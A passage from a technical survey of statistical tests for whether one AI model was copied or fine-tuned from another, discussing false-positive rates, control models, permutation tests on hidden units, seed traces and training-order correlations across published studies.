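*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) is a closer parallel to theft testing. It describes a way to check whether a hosted service secretly uses a cheaper model for some requests. The tester asks the service for random numbers or strings, because each model has its own biases when producing them. In one experiment, a substitute model answered 30% of the requests. A test based on e-values stopped after about 28 queries on average for one substitute and 68 for another, and detected both more than 99% of the time.

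At α = 0.05, that test falsely flagged 0.45% of honest services. A sequential probability ratio test, an older method that compares two specific hypotheses, flagged 2.35%. Both rates come from simulated streams of answers from one reference model, so they reflect random variation in sampling but not differences among honest services.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin still prefer to fix the number of queries in advance for their main method, because the customer then knows what an audit will cost. When only the randomness of the model's answers had changed, the e-value test detected the change less than 1% of the time within the limit of 200 queries. An owner of private data with equally weak evidence could reveal many examples without reaching a result, and so should set a maximum before starting.

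## How is the threshold set, and what false-positive rate does it deliver?

The owner needs a threshold, which is the weakest test result that would justify an accusation. Most researchers require a p-value below 0.05 or 0.01. Both figures are conventions, and Nikolić and colleagues use 0.05 because it is a common default. Neither is based on the consequences of a false accusation or the number of suspects the owner tests.

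In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued for judging membership inference attacks by a much stricter standard. They measured how many training examples each attack detects while wrongly flagging at most about 0.1% of unseen ones. Most earlier attacks did badly on this measure, because an attack can be right fairly often on average without identifying any single example with confidence.

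### Cut-offs taken from other models

Instead of using p-values, a judge can also set a cut-off on the match rate itself, using models whose history is known. Liu and colleagues describe three rules for choosing it. Suppose the fingerprint has 100 questions, five independent models match on 20, 24, 27, 31 and 38 of them, and five extracted copies match on 62, 70, 75, 81 and 90.

| Rule | Cut-off in the example | Whom it favours |
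|---|---|---|
| Highest independent model | 38 | The accuser |
| Lowest extracted copy | 62 | The suspect |
| Average of all ten models | 51.8 | Neither side clearly |

The first rule misses almost no copies, but another innocent model may well match on more than 38 questions. If that model is a random draw from the same population as the five controls, it has a one in six chance of matching on more questions than any of them. The second rule makes false claims hard to make, but a thief can evade it just by altering a copy until it matches on fewer than 62 questions. Liu and colleagues consider the average the most sensible choice in practice.

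None of the three rules has a stated false-positive rate. The average also depends on the mix of models, so a judge who tested nine independent models and one copy would get a much lower cut-off. The second rule protects innocent suspects only if copies score higher than innocent models, and the split-data experiment on CIFAR10 gave reason to doubt that they do.

Liu and colleagues add that the judge must fix one cut-off for all claims before receiving any. The judge therefore has to train a separate source model, make a fingerprint for it and measure scores on that fingerprint. This assumes that innocent models score about as high on the accuser's fingerprint as on the judge's.

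Some methods learn the score itself from examples of copies and independent models, then apply a cut-off to it. With too few examples, the learned score can overfit those models and work poorly on new ones. *LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by enlarging the training sets with checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model saved during training. In its default experiments each set came from a single trained model, yet on CIFAR100 the method reached an AUC of 0.936, against 0.676 for an older method called MetaV. Checkpoints help to train a score, but snapshots of one innocent model give little evidence of how often the test would wrongly flag other innocent models.

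### A tester with control models

Nikolić and colleagues' tester for language models checks whether the suspect model matches the owner's model more often than it matches any control model, rather than applying a fixed cut-off to the match rate.

The tester first draws T random prompts. Five commercial language models wrote these prompts, which are unfinished sentences of five to twenty words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". The researchers avoided sentences with an obvious next word, because nearly every model would complete those the same way. Each model receives the same prompts and returns its most likely next token. The match rate μ is the share of prompts on which the suspect and the owner's model return the same token, and μᵢ is the same share for the suspect and control model i.

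For each control, the null hypothesis is that μ is no higher than μᵢ. A z-test, which compares two proportions in large samples, gives the p-value. For two separate samples of T prompts, the usual statistic is

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √([μ(1 − μ) + μᵢ(1 − μᵢ)] / T)

If the suspect matches the owner's model on 500 of 1,000 prompts and a control on 450, z is 2.24 and the p-value is about 0.013.

With m controls there are m p-values. The Holm-Bonferroni method sorts them from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on up to the largest, which it compares with α. The owner accuses only if every p-value passes.

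A second version handles a suspect whose parent is unknown. It pools the candidate parents with the controls and finds the model that the suspect matches most often. If that model is a control, the test stops. Otherwise, the test compares that candidate with all the other models in the same way. Nikolić and colleagues used this version for their main experiments.

### Accuracy on 600 models

The experiments covered more than 600 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The BENCH-A benchmark has ten popular pre-trained models with one to four billion parameters and ten fine-tuned derivatives of each. BENCH-B has smaller models, of which 57 are pre-trained, 383 are derivatives and 148 have no known parent. All the pre-trained models in a benchmark served as its controls.

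With 3,000 prompts, the tester had a precision of 90–95% and a recall of 80–90%. Precision is the share of accusations that are correct. Recall is the share of derived models that the test detects, so it estimates the test's power. The table shows how precision and recall change with fewer prompts.

| Prompts | BENCH-A precision | BENCH-A recall | BENCH-B precision | BENCH-B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
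| 500 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

More prompts raise recall but lower precision. Nikolić and colleagues explain that a small sample detects only strong similarities, which usually come from derivation, while a large one also detects weaker similarities between unrelated models. The random choice of prompts matters much less than their number. Five fresh sets of 1,000 prompts gave precisions between 0.98 and 1.00 on BENCH-A and between 0.93 and 0.95 on BENCH-B.

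Precision depends heavily on the controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, it fell to 55% on BENCH-A and below 10% on BENCH-B, which contains specialised models for subjects such as medicine and programming. A programming model may match another programming model far more often than four general ones. An owner can reduce this problem by choosing controls from the same field as the suspected parent.

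The researchers also tried drawing 64 candidates for each prompt and keeping the one that best separated the pre-trained models. This gave similar accuracy with 500 prompts instead of 3,000, but they acknowledge that the usual statistical guarantees no longer apply to prompts selected this way.

Two later papers tried the method on other models. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) ran the tester on 176 language models from 16 families. The tester found 146 of 160 true parent-derivative pairs and wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

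In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) tested the match rate alone, without the controls and z-tests, on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. They set the cut-off so that 1% of the unrelated pairs would exceed it. The match rate detected 82% of the related pairs when every model received the bare prompt, but only 19% when chat models received it in their normal chat format, which can add hidden instructions. A suspect that sells a chatbot will usually offer only the chat format, so the owner's test may have much less power than the benchmarks suggest.

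### What the precision figures leave out

Precision also depends on how many of the tested models are derived, so subtracting it from one does not give the false-positive rate. The benchmarks contained many derived models and few that were not.

Each of the 100 suspects in BENCH-A is derived from one of the ten pre-trained models. A false positive there means the test picked the wrong parent, so BENCH-A cannot show how often the test would flag a model that has no parent among the ten.

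BENCH-B does include 148 such models, but Nikolić and colleagues do not report how many of them the test flagged. Their published recall and precision give a rough upper limit on the false-positive rate. At 2,000 prompts, a recall of 0.77 means about 295 correct detections, and a precision of 0.92 means about 26 wrong ones. The false-positive rate would be 17% if all 26 were among the 148 independent models, and zero if all were derivatives linked to the wrong parent. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 8% for 500 prompts.

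Precision was close to 100% when suspected parents were tested one at a time. But the wrong parents were drawn at random, so a false positive occurred only when the test favoured a wrong model and that model happened to be the one drawn. An owner, by contrast, usually tests a model because it already looks similar.

The single error in 2,400 pairs has the same limitation. Li and colleagues made those pairs from only 160 suspects and 16 original models, and each suspect's true parent was one of the 16. If the true parent was among the controls, another owner's model could be wrongly identified as the parent only if it matched the suspect more often than the true parent did. When a suspect has no parent in the pool, a wrong model only has to match it more often than other unrelated models do.

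### The match rates are paired

Every model answers the same prompts, so the two match rates in each comparison are not independent. On an easy prompt, the suspect tends to match both the owner's model and the control, and on a hard one it may match neither. Only the prompts where it matches exactly one of them can show which is closer to the suspect. The tester's z-test uses only the two match rates and the number of prompts, so it ignores this dependence.

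McNemar's test is a standard method for paired results like these. Let b be the number of prompts on which the suspect matches only the owner's model, and c the number on which it matches only the control. Then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

In the earlier example, the suspect matched the owner's model on 500 prompts and the control matched it on 450. Suppose both matched it on 350 of the same prompts. Then b is 150, c is 100, and z is 3.16, with a p-value of 0.0008 instead of 0.013. If the overlap had been 225, the number expected by chance, z would be 2.24, the same as in the ordinary test.

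With random prompts, the overlap probably exceeds chance, so the ordinary z-test understates the evidence and loses some power. With prompts selected to make the models disagree, the overlap might fall below chance, because the suspect can match both models only where they match each other. The ordinary test would then overstate the evidence.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, do use the pairing. They calculate the differences between models on each prompt and obtain p-values by shuffling the scores among the models within each prompt. This measures more precisely which model is closest to the suspect, but it does not show whether the closeness comes from copying.

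### Requiring every test to reject

Nikolić and colleagues use Holm-Bonferroni because running many tests normally increases the chance of at least one false positive. That is a problem when any one rejection is enough for an accusation, but here the owner needs a rejection from every test.

Suppose at least one control, say number seven, is as close to the suspect as the owner's model is. The owner can then accuse only if test seven wrongly rejects its null hypothesis, which happens with probability at most α. The other tests can only prevent an accusation, so the owner can run each test at the full level α and the overall error rate is still at most α. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

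The Holm-Bonferroni correction makes the tester stricter than necessary. If tests against three controls give p-values of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, each rejects at α = 0.05 without the correction. With it, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.05/3, or about 0.017, so no test rejects and the accusation is blocked. In practice the loss of power is probably small, because most controls are so unlike the suspect that their p-values are tiny.

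The version for unknown parents differs because it uses the data to choose which model to test. If two candidate parents are equally close to the suspect and all other models are far behind, chance decides which of the two comes first. Either could lead by enough to pass, so the false-positive rate is 2α, or 10% when α is 5%. Holm-Bonferroni does not prevent this, since it compares the largest p-value with α itself. Halving α would bring the rate back to 5%.

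### Luck of the prompts and differences between models

These calculations cover only the error that comes from the choice of prompts. If the owner repeated the test on the same models with new prompts, the match rates would change slightly, and α limits the chance that such a change causes an accusation. Nikolić and colleagues say they can offer no such guarantee for their assumptions that derivation explains high similarity and that the controls give a fair baseline. Experiments have to test those assumptions. For training data, Zhang, Das and colleagues likewise distinguished error rates over texts from error rates over models.

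The null hypothesis is that at least one control is as close to the suspect as the owner's model is. Rejecting it shows that the owner's model is the closest of those compared, but one of them has to be the closest even if the suspect is innocent. Suppose the suspect, the owner's model and ten controls are all unrelated. With unlimited prompts, the owner would know the match rates almost exactly, so the test would reject the null whenever the owner's model was the closest. If the owner's model is as likely to be the closest as any control, the false-positive rate is 1/11, or 9%, however small α is. With 57 controls, it would be 1/58, or 1.7%.

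In the version for unknown parents, every pre-trained model may be a candidate parent. With enough prompts, the test would then link almost every independent suspect to some parent. This is consistent with precision falling as the number of prompts grew.

As with dataset inference, a larger sample can push the false-positive rate past α. Suppose the owner's match rate with innocent suspects averages three percentage points below that of the closest control. This gap has a standard deviation of three points across suspects, and the match rates are all near one third. The table gives the share of innocent suspects that fail a one-sided z-test at α = 0.05.

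| Prompts | Innocent suspects that fail |
|---|---|
| 500 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
| No limit | 16% |

The last figure is the share of innocent suspects that really are closer to the owner's model than to any control. More prompts cannot reduce it, and neither can a smaller α once the sample is large enough. The owner would need better controls or a minimum-effect test. Separate models can be quite similar. On 1,000 random prompts, two of BENCH-B's pre-trained models, GPT-2 Large and Megatron-GPT2, returned the same token 64% of the time, compared with an average of 33% for pairs of pre-trained models.

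### How many innocent models does the owner need?

The only direct way to measure the false-positive rate is to run the complete test on models known to be independent and count the accusations. A clean record on a few models proves little. If the true rate is p, the probability of no accusations against n innocent models is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves this probability at 5% is the upper 95% confidence bound:

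p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Innocent models tested, none accused | Upper 95% bound on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 57 | 5.1% |
| 148 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A test that flags none of ten innocent models could still have a false-positive rate of about one in four, the upper limit at 95% confidence. For larger samples with no false positives, that limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of innocent models tested. A single false positive raises it to about 4.7/n, so an owner who finds one needs around 470 innocent models in total to show that the rate is below 1%.

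The formula assumes that the innocent models are a random sample of those the owner might accuse. Ten fine-tuned versions of one pre-trained model share most of their behaviour and may provide little more information than one. Counting Li and colleagues' 2,400 unrelated pairs as separate models would give a bound of 0.2%, while counting only the 160 suspects gives 2.9%. Even 2.9% is too low, because the suspects come from only 16 families.

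The owner also needs to measure the false-positive rate on different models from the ones used to set the cut-off. If the cut-off is the highest score among ten controls, none of the ten can exceed it, so measuring on those same controls will give a rate of zero whatever the true rate is.

Researchers can train 299 small image classifiers, but there may not be 299 separately pre-trained language models that resemble the one in dispute. The alternative is to assume a shape for the distribution of innocent scores. If the scores of n controls follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the owner can calculate

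t = (suspect's score − m) / (s√(1 + 1/n))

and compare it with the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With ten controls, the suspect has to score about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean for a p-value of 0.01, and 6.3 for a p-value of 0.0001. This calculation treats each model as one observation, so it includes the differences between innocent models that the z-test leaves out. But ten scores cannot show whether the bell curve holds six standard deviations from the mean, so the smaller p-value rests almost entirely on the assumption.

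### Testing many suspects

An owner might test every model on a public platform. Among 1,000 independent models, a test with a true false-positive rate of 5% would produce about 50 false accusations. To keep the chance of even one false accusation below 5%, the owner could divide α = 0.05 by the 1,000 suspects and require p-values below 0.00005.

Another option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of accusations that are wrong. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) does this for claims about many training examples at once by adjusting the estimated probability for each example before comparing it with the significance level. The same approach would suit an owner testing many suspect models, but either correction works only if the p-values are valid for innocent models.

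Testing one suspect against many possible owners also raises the risk of a false positive. Qiu and colleagues applied several existing methods, including the tester of Nikolić and colleagues, to suspects with no parent in the pool of candidates, checking one candidate at a time. The methods made more false links as the pool grew. Qiu and colleagues' own method compares all the candidates together, and they report more than 95% accuracy in identifying the right parents or finding that there were none. Their formal guarantee, however, covers only the error of missing a true parent. In large samples, the list of suspected parents will include all the true ones with probability at least 1 − α. If a suspect has no parent, any list meets that condition, so the guarantee does not limit false accusations.

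The share of accusations that are correct also depends on the base rate, the proportion of suspects that are derived models. Suppose 5 of 1,000 suspects are derived and the test has 90% power, so it detects 4.5 of the five on average. The number of false accusations depends on α, which the table treats as the true false-positive rate.

| α | False accusations expected | Share of accusations that are correct |
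|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49.8 | 8% |
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 31% |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 82% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 98% |

On a platform where only one model in 200 is derived, eleven of every twelve accusations would be false at the conventional 0.05 threshold. BENCH-B's precision of about 92% would not carry over to such a platform, because 383 of the benchmark's 531 suspects (72%) were derived.

Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.0001 while keeping 90% power takes about three times as many samples, according to the formula for comparing two groups. The extra samples help only if innocent models are flagged as stolen that rarely. If 1% of innocent models resemble the owner's model so closely that the test flags them at any sample size, about 31% of accusations will be correct even at α = 0.0001.

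### The same evidence as a likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio states how much a result should change the odds that a suspect model is derived:

likelihood ratio = P(result if derived) / P(result if independent)

A positive result multiplies the odds that the model was stolen by the test's power divided by its false-positive rate. At 90% power, this multiplier is 18 for a false-positive rate of 0.05 and 9,000 for a rate of 0.0001.

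With 5 derived models among 1,000 suspects, the odds before the test are 5 to 995, or 1 to 199. A likelihood ratio of 18 raises the odds to 18 to 199, a probability of 8%, and a ratio of 9,000 raises the probability to 98%, as in the table. If the owner had good reason before the test to think derivation was as likely as not, a ratio of 18 would raise the probability to 95%. The likelihood ratio measures only the strength of the test result, and a judge may want to assess whatever else is known about the suspect separately.

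Negative results also have a likelihood ratio. With 90% power and α = 0.05, the ratio for an "inconclusive" result is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, so the odds of derivation fall by a factor of nine or ten. With 20% power the ratio is 0.84, so the odds fall by only about 16%.

The owner can also use the exact score instead of only the fact that it passed a threshold. If innocent models match 25% of the time, eight matches out of ten secret questions give a likelihood ratio of about 780, the same as the wealth in the sequential test. If they match half the time, the ratio is only 6.9. With prior odds of 1 to 199, the probability that the suspect model was derived from the owner's is 80% in the first case and 3% in the second.

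Carlini and colleagues based a membership inference attack on a likelihood ratio and found it ten times as powerful as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. Zhang, Das and colleagues explain that both likelihoods in such attacks describe how results vary when a developer retrains the model. The likelihoods therefore account for differences between models, but an accuser would have to retrain a commercial model to estimate them.

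The number of controls also limits the likelihood ratio the owner can defend. If the power is 90% and the test flags none of ten innocent models, the false-positive rate could be as high as 26%, so a cautious owner can claim a ratio of only about 3.5 for a positive result. Starting from odds of 1 to 199, that gives a 1.7% probability of derivation. If the test flags none of 299 innocent models, the ratio rises to 90 and the probability to 31%.

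## When is a p-value exact?

To learn how innocent models score, an owner usually has to find and test some, but there are seldom enough. Some tests avoid this problem by using randomness from the owner's training. Before training starts, software fills a model's weights with random numbers and usually shuffles the training data. An independent developer had no access to those random draws, so an independent model can match them only by chance. The owner can calculate the probability of such a match because the owner knows how the software made the draws and can repeat the procedure.

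Suppose an owner trained on 1,000 passages in a random order and finds that the suspect model predicts the later passages slightly better. The owner shuffles the list of positions 99 times and recalculates the correlation each time, without retraining anything. If the suspect is independent, the real order is simply one of 100 equally likely orders, and it has a 1 in 100 chance of giving the highest correlation. Statisticians call such orders exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change any probabilities. With T redrawn orders,

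p = (1 + number of redrawn orders that score at least as high) / (T + 1)

where the 1 counts the real order.

A p-value is exact if, for any independent model and any sample size, the probability of getting a p-value of α or less is at most α. This guarantee holds even if a rival trained its independent model on similar data or the same data. Dataset inference has this guarantee only if the owner chose at random which examples to train on and which to hold back.

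Qiu and colleagues compute p-values by shuffling similarity scores among the candidate parents, but the scores were not randomly assigned to the candidates, so shuffling does not make the p-values exact. Two candidates can be equally close to the suspect on average while one's scores vary much more from prompt to prompt, and swapping their scores would then change the joint probability of the scores. Qiu and colleagues prove only that their p-values become valid as the numbers of prompts and shuffles grow without limit.

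*TokenPrint* (2026) measures how much two models' most likely next tokens overlap on 250 prompts. Its baseline comes from 200 random mismatches, each comparing one model's response to a prompt with the other model's response to a different prompt. This removes the overlap any two models would have on unrelated prompts, but not the overlap between two models, neither of which was copied from the other, that answer the same prompt alike because both have learned the same fact, such as the capital of France.

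### Renumbering the hidden units

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents an exact test based on a model's initialisation, the random numbers that fill it before training. The null hypothesis is that two models started from independent initialisations.

Redrawing an initialisation would normally mean training the whole model again. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by using a symmetry in the feed-forward network, which is part of every layer of a language model. In models like Meta's Llama, it computes

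f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux))

where x is the input, G, U and D are weight matrices, σ is a fixed function applied to each number, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The numbers in the middle of this calculation belong to hidden units. Unit 7, for example, consists of row 7 of G, row 7 of U and column 7 of D. Moving those rows and columns together to position 12 renumbers the unit without changing the output.

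The software drew each unit's initial weights in the same way, so every numbering of the units was equally likely before training. Standard training methods also treat all units alike, so renumbering the units before training gives the same finished model as renumbering them afterwards. Training was therefore just as likely to produce a renumbered copy of the finished model as the original. The owner can make 99 such copies with very little compute.

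The owner then compares the suspect with the original and with each copy. An independent suspect has no reason to resemble the original more than the copies. In a fine-tuned model, however, unit 7 still resembles the owner's unit 7, so the original is the closest of the 100. The p-value is then 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 copies. (Read literally, the paper's pseudocode would return 0 in this case, but its theorem and results use 0.01.)

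The proof assumes nothing about how the suspect's developer trained, but it requires that the owner's training not treat units differently according to their number. Giving each numbered unit its own learning rate would break this rule. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is allowed because Zhu and colleagues extend the proof to cover it.

### Smaller p-values without more shuffles

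A p-value of one in a million would require 999,999 renumbered copies, each compared with the suspect across billions of weights. To avoid this computation, Zhu and colleagues designed a similarity measure whose distribution for independent models is already known.

Their method compares every hidden unit in the owner's model with every unit in the same layer of the suspect, using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. In a fine-tuned copy, most units pair with the same-numbered unit, but in an independent model every pairing is equally likely. A layer with five units has 120 possible pairings, so an independent model has a 1 in 120 chance of pairing all five with the same-numbered units.

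Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the pairing comes to that perfect match. If dᵢ is the difference between the number of unit i and the number of its partner, and h is the number of units, then

r = 1 − 6(d₁² + … + dₕ²) / (h(h² − 1))

The last step converts r to a p-value with the same t formula that tests an ordinary correlation. This is an approximation, and for thousands of units it is very accurate except in the extreme tail. For example, a layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 units, so the true p-value for a perfect match is 1 divided by 11,008 factorial, which has nearly 40,000 zeros after the decimal point, but the t formula gives zero.

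The owner could renumber each layer separately, so the p-values from different layers are independent of one another if the models are. This allows Zhu and colleagues to combine them with Fisher's method, which calculates

X = −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L)

for L layers and compares X with a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom. If each of 32 layers had an unremarkable p-value of 0.1, X would be 147 and the combined p-value about 0.00000002.

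### Twenty-one models and a leak

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture as Llama 7B. In 69 pairs the models were dependent, meaning they belonged to the same family tree, and the tests identified all 69. For the other 141 pairs, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for independent models.

The table shows some of the comparisons with Llama 2 7B. The first column of p-values comes from 99 renumbered copies and the total distance between the weights. The others come from matching hidden units by their weights or by their activations, the numbers the units produce when the model runs.

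| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Relation | 99 copies | Matching by weights | Matching by activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B (first generation) | Independent | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 1.1 | Independent | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Amber | Independent | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA | Independent | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Derived | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
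| CodeLlama | Derived | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma | Derived | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

Llemma is a hard case because its developers trained it on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used for Llama 2. Comparing outputs would have been misleading here because CodeLlama's next-token probabilities differed more from Llama 2's than did those of two independent models, Amber and the first Llama.

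Earlier researchers had rejected the distance between weights as evidence because some related models lie further apart than some unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues found that it worked well once they compared it with distances to renumbered copies. They suggest that this comparison puts the raw distances on a common scale.

The innocent model that is hardest to tell from a stolen one is a model trained in the same way on the same data. Dataset inference has produced false positives on such models. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the OLMo 7B architecture on one dataset, varying only the initialisation and the order of the data. At four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens, the p-values were between 0.64 and 0.82 for matching by weights and between 0.12 and 0.48 for matching by activations. This is only one pair of models, early in training, but the exact tests do not depend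 on such experiments for their false-positive rate.

The tests also showed that Miqu-70B shares weights with Llama 2 70B. Miqu is a leaked model from the French company Mistral, and Zhu and colleagues cite a post in which Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak. Miqu's p-value against Llama 2 70B was below 10⁻³⁰⁷, while two other models of the same size and architecture had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. The release history makes Llama 2 the obvious source. The leak may have wronged Mistral, but Meta's licence determines whether Mistral was entitled to build on Llama 2.

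### Giving up exactness to catch a disguised copy

A thief can defeat the matching test by renumbering the hidden units after copying the model. The model's outputs stay the same, but unit 7 is no longer in position 7. The p-value remains valid, so innocent models are at no greater risk of being flagged, but the test loses its power to detect the copy.

Zhu and colleagues' robust version matches the two models' hidden units twice, once using the outputs of G and once using those of U, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It does not use the units' numbering. A thief who renumbers the units has to reorder the rows of G and U in the same way, so both matchings recover the same reordering. For an independent model, the two matchings should be unrelated.

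"Should be" is weaker than a proof, because no random draw separates row 7 of G from row 7 of U. They belong to the same unit and train together. If training tends to produce the same kinds of unit in every language model, both matchings could favour the same partners even when the suspect is innocent. Zhu and colleagues therefore call their result a statistic that behaves like a p-value. It was spread nearly evenly between 0 and 1 over the 141 independent pairs, and was below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every dependent pair. For the two OLMo models, it fell with longer training, from 0.81 to 0.44, 0.34 and finally 0.027. This isn't alarming, since an innocent pair has up to a 19% chance of producing at least one value below 0.05 in four tries, but it would be worth checking whether the value keeps falling.

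The robust version also works on models of different sizes and can compare individual layers. Meta had said that it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning (removing parts of) Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu and colleagues compared all 32 layers of the larger model with all 28 of the smaller one and could tell which layers Meta had kept. They counted a match only if the statistic was below 0.0001. If the statistic were a p-value, that cut-off would produce about 0.09 false matches on average across the 896 comparisons.

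Thakur and Khoury deal with renumbering differently, by multiplying the matrices at the two ends of each block, which gives the same product however the hidden units are numbered. They then subtract a component that all trained models of this type share and compare what is left. Llama 2's chat version scored 0.995 against Llama 2 7B, CodeLlama scored 0.336, and none of seven independent models scored above 0.0004.

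The gap between those scores is enormous, but the p-value is weak. Thakur and Khoury treat independent models, rather than renumbered copies, as the exchangeable items. If the suspect scores higher than all n of them, the p-value is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.125 for seven models. Even 0.125 is too low, because two of the seven are versions of OpenLLaMA and two are versions of Baichuan, and Thakur and Khoury warn that models with a common root do not count separately. Reaching 0.01 would take 99 independently trained models of the same shape. Zhu and colleagues reached 0.01 with 99 renumbered copies of a single model.

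### Traces of the seed

The random numbers in an initialisation are generated from a seed, a starting number that a developer gives to the software. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *SeedPrints* that the seed affects a model's behaviour even before training. They fed 10,000 random sequences of tokens to an untrained model similar to Llama. About 20% of the vocabulary accounted for its preferred next token on 80% of the sequences, and which tokens it preferred depended on the seed. After training, the correlation with the original preferences was only about 0.006, but it settled above the random baseline.

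Their test gives both models the same random inputs and finds the output positions that score lowest in both. For each position, it measures the correlation between the two models' rankings of the inputs. It then compares these correlations with correlations between sets of random numbers, using a threshold of 0.01.

The test linked each of four small models to its own initialisation and not to any other model's. It also linked Llama 2 7B to five models fine-tuned from it, including CodeLlama, which was trained on 500 billion further tokens. CodeLlama's p-value was 0.002, compared with less than 10⁻³⁰⁷ from matching hidden units, so the outputs give much weaker evidence of the seed than the weights do.

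These p-values are not exact. The baseline consists of random numbers, but two real language models might agree slightly on random inputs because both have learned which tokens are rare. The correlations at different positions also come from the same inputs, so they are not independent. Tong and colleagues advise against interpreting extreme values, and treat 10⁻²⁶⁰ as no stronger evidence than 10⁻²⁰.

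One of their results bears on the Pangu accusation. They applied Yoon and colleagues' comparison of attention weights to two unrelated models, trained from different seeds on the same text, one of which was then trained further on children's stories. The correlation was 0.950, higher than the 0.927 between Pangu and Qwen. A real descendant that had been trained further on computer code scored only 0.489. These models had 12 layers against Qwen's 48, which makes high correlations by chance more likely, but the result shows that unrelated models can score as high as Pangu and Qwen did.

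Two models can also be dependent without either developer having copied the other. If both developers ran the same public code with its default seed, their models could start from identical weights. The null hypothesis of independent initialisations would then be false, and a test might well link the models. Tong and colleagues note that seeds have no clear copyright status. An owner who drew the seed at random and kept it private can rule out a shared default seed as the explanation.

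### The order of the training data

An owner who can only query the suspect model needs a different random draw. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, by Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, uses the shuffled order of the owner's training data. Language models remember recent training passages better than earlier ones, but the earlier ones leave traces, like the older text on a palimpsest, a parchment that has been scraped clean and written on again.

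The owner takes a random sample of training passages, records each one's position in the training order, and obtains the log-probability that the suspect model assigns to it. The test statistic is the Spearman correlation between log-probability and position. If the model comes from the owner's training run, it should tend to assign higher probabilities to later passages. If it is independent, any correlation is due to chance, because the owner shuffled the training data.

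Every passage in this test comes from the owner's training data, and only its position in the training order matters. The owner therefore does not need text that nobody trained on, a requirement that was the main difficulty with dataset inference for language models. A suspect model trained on the same passages in a different order still counts as independent under this null hypothesis.

Some passages are far easier to predict than others, which hides the effect of order. Kuditipudi and colleagues reduce this variation by subtracting the log-probability that a reference model assigns to the same passage. The p-value stays exact as long as the reference model is also independent of the owner's order. For one 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, tested with 20 million tokens of queries, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference model, 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference, and 8 × 10⁻²⁰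 with a sister model.

### Why a tiny correlation is enough

The correlations in these experiments were typically between 0.001 and 0.1. An effect that small would be useless in a test that compares a suspect model with other models, because independent models could easily differ from one another by more. In this test, an independent model's correlation averages exactly zero over the possible shuffles, so a small correlation can still be evidence. The table gives the p-value for a correlation of 0.01.

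| Passages | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 0.0008 |
| 1,000,000 | about 10⁻²³ |

Unlike dataset inference and the tester with control models, this test gains power from a larger sample without raising its false-positive rate, because a random shuffle leaves no real differences between innocent models to detect.

The stated false-positive rate therefore holds for any single innocent model, however unusual, but only as an average over shuffles, and the owner shuffled the data only once. If that shuffle happened to place easily predicted passages late, several innocent models could be falsely accused together, since the same passages would be easy for all of them to predict. Testing 1,000 innocent models at α = 0.01 would still produce ten false accusations on average, but they might come in clusters. Subtracting a reference model's predictions should reduce this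 clustering.

### Results on Pythia and OLMo

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that other developers or the original teams had made from Pythia and OLMo by fine-tuning, preference training or averaging several sets of weights. They report p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six, although their detailed results show seven exceptions. Four of the exceptions were fine-tuned from the smallest Pythia models in the experiment. In three of those four, the fine-tuning that hid the model's origin also made it much worse at predicting ordinary text.

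Six models trained on neither of the two Pythia orders served as controls, and all their p-values were above 0.1. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, published as trained on the Pile without duplicate documents, had a p-value of 0.91 for that version's order but about 10⁻⁶⁰ for the order of the full Pile. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that the published description is probably wrong.

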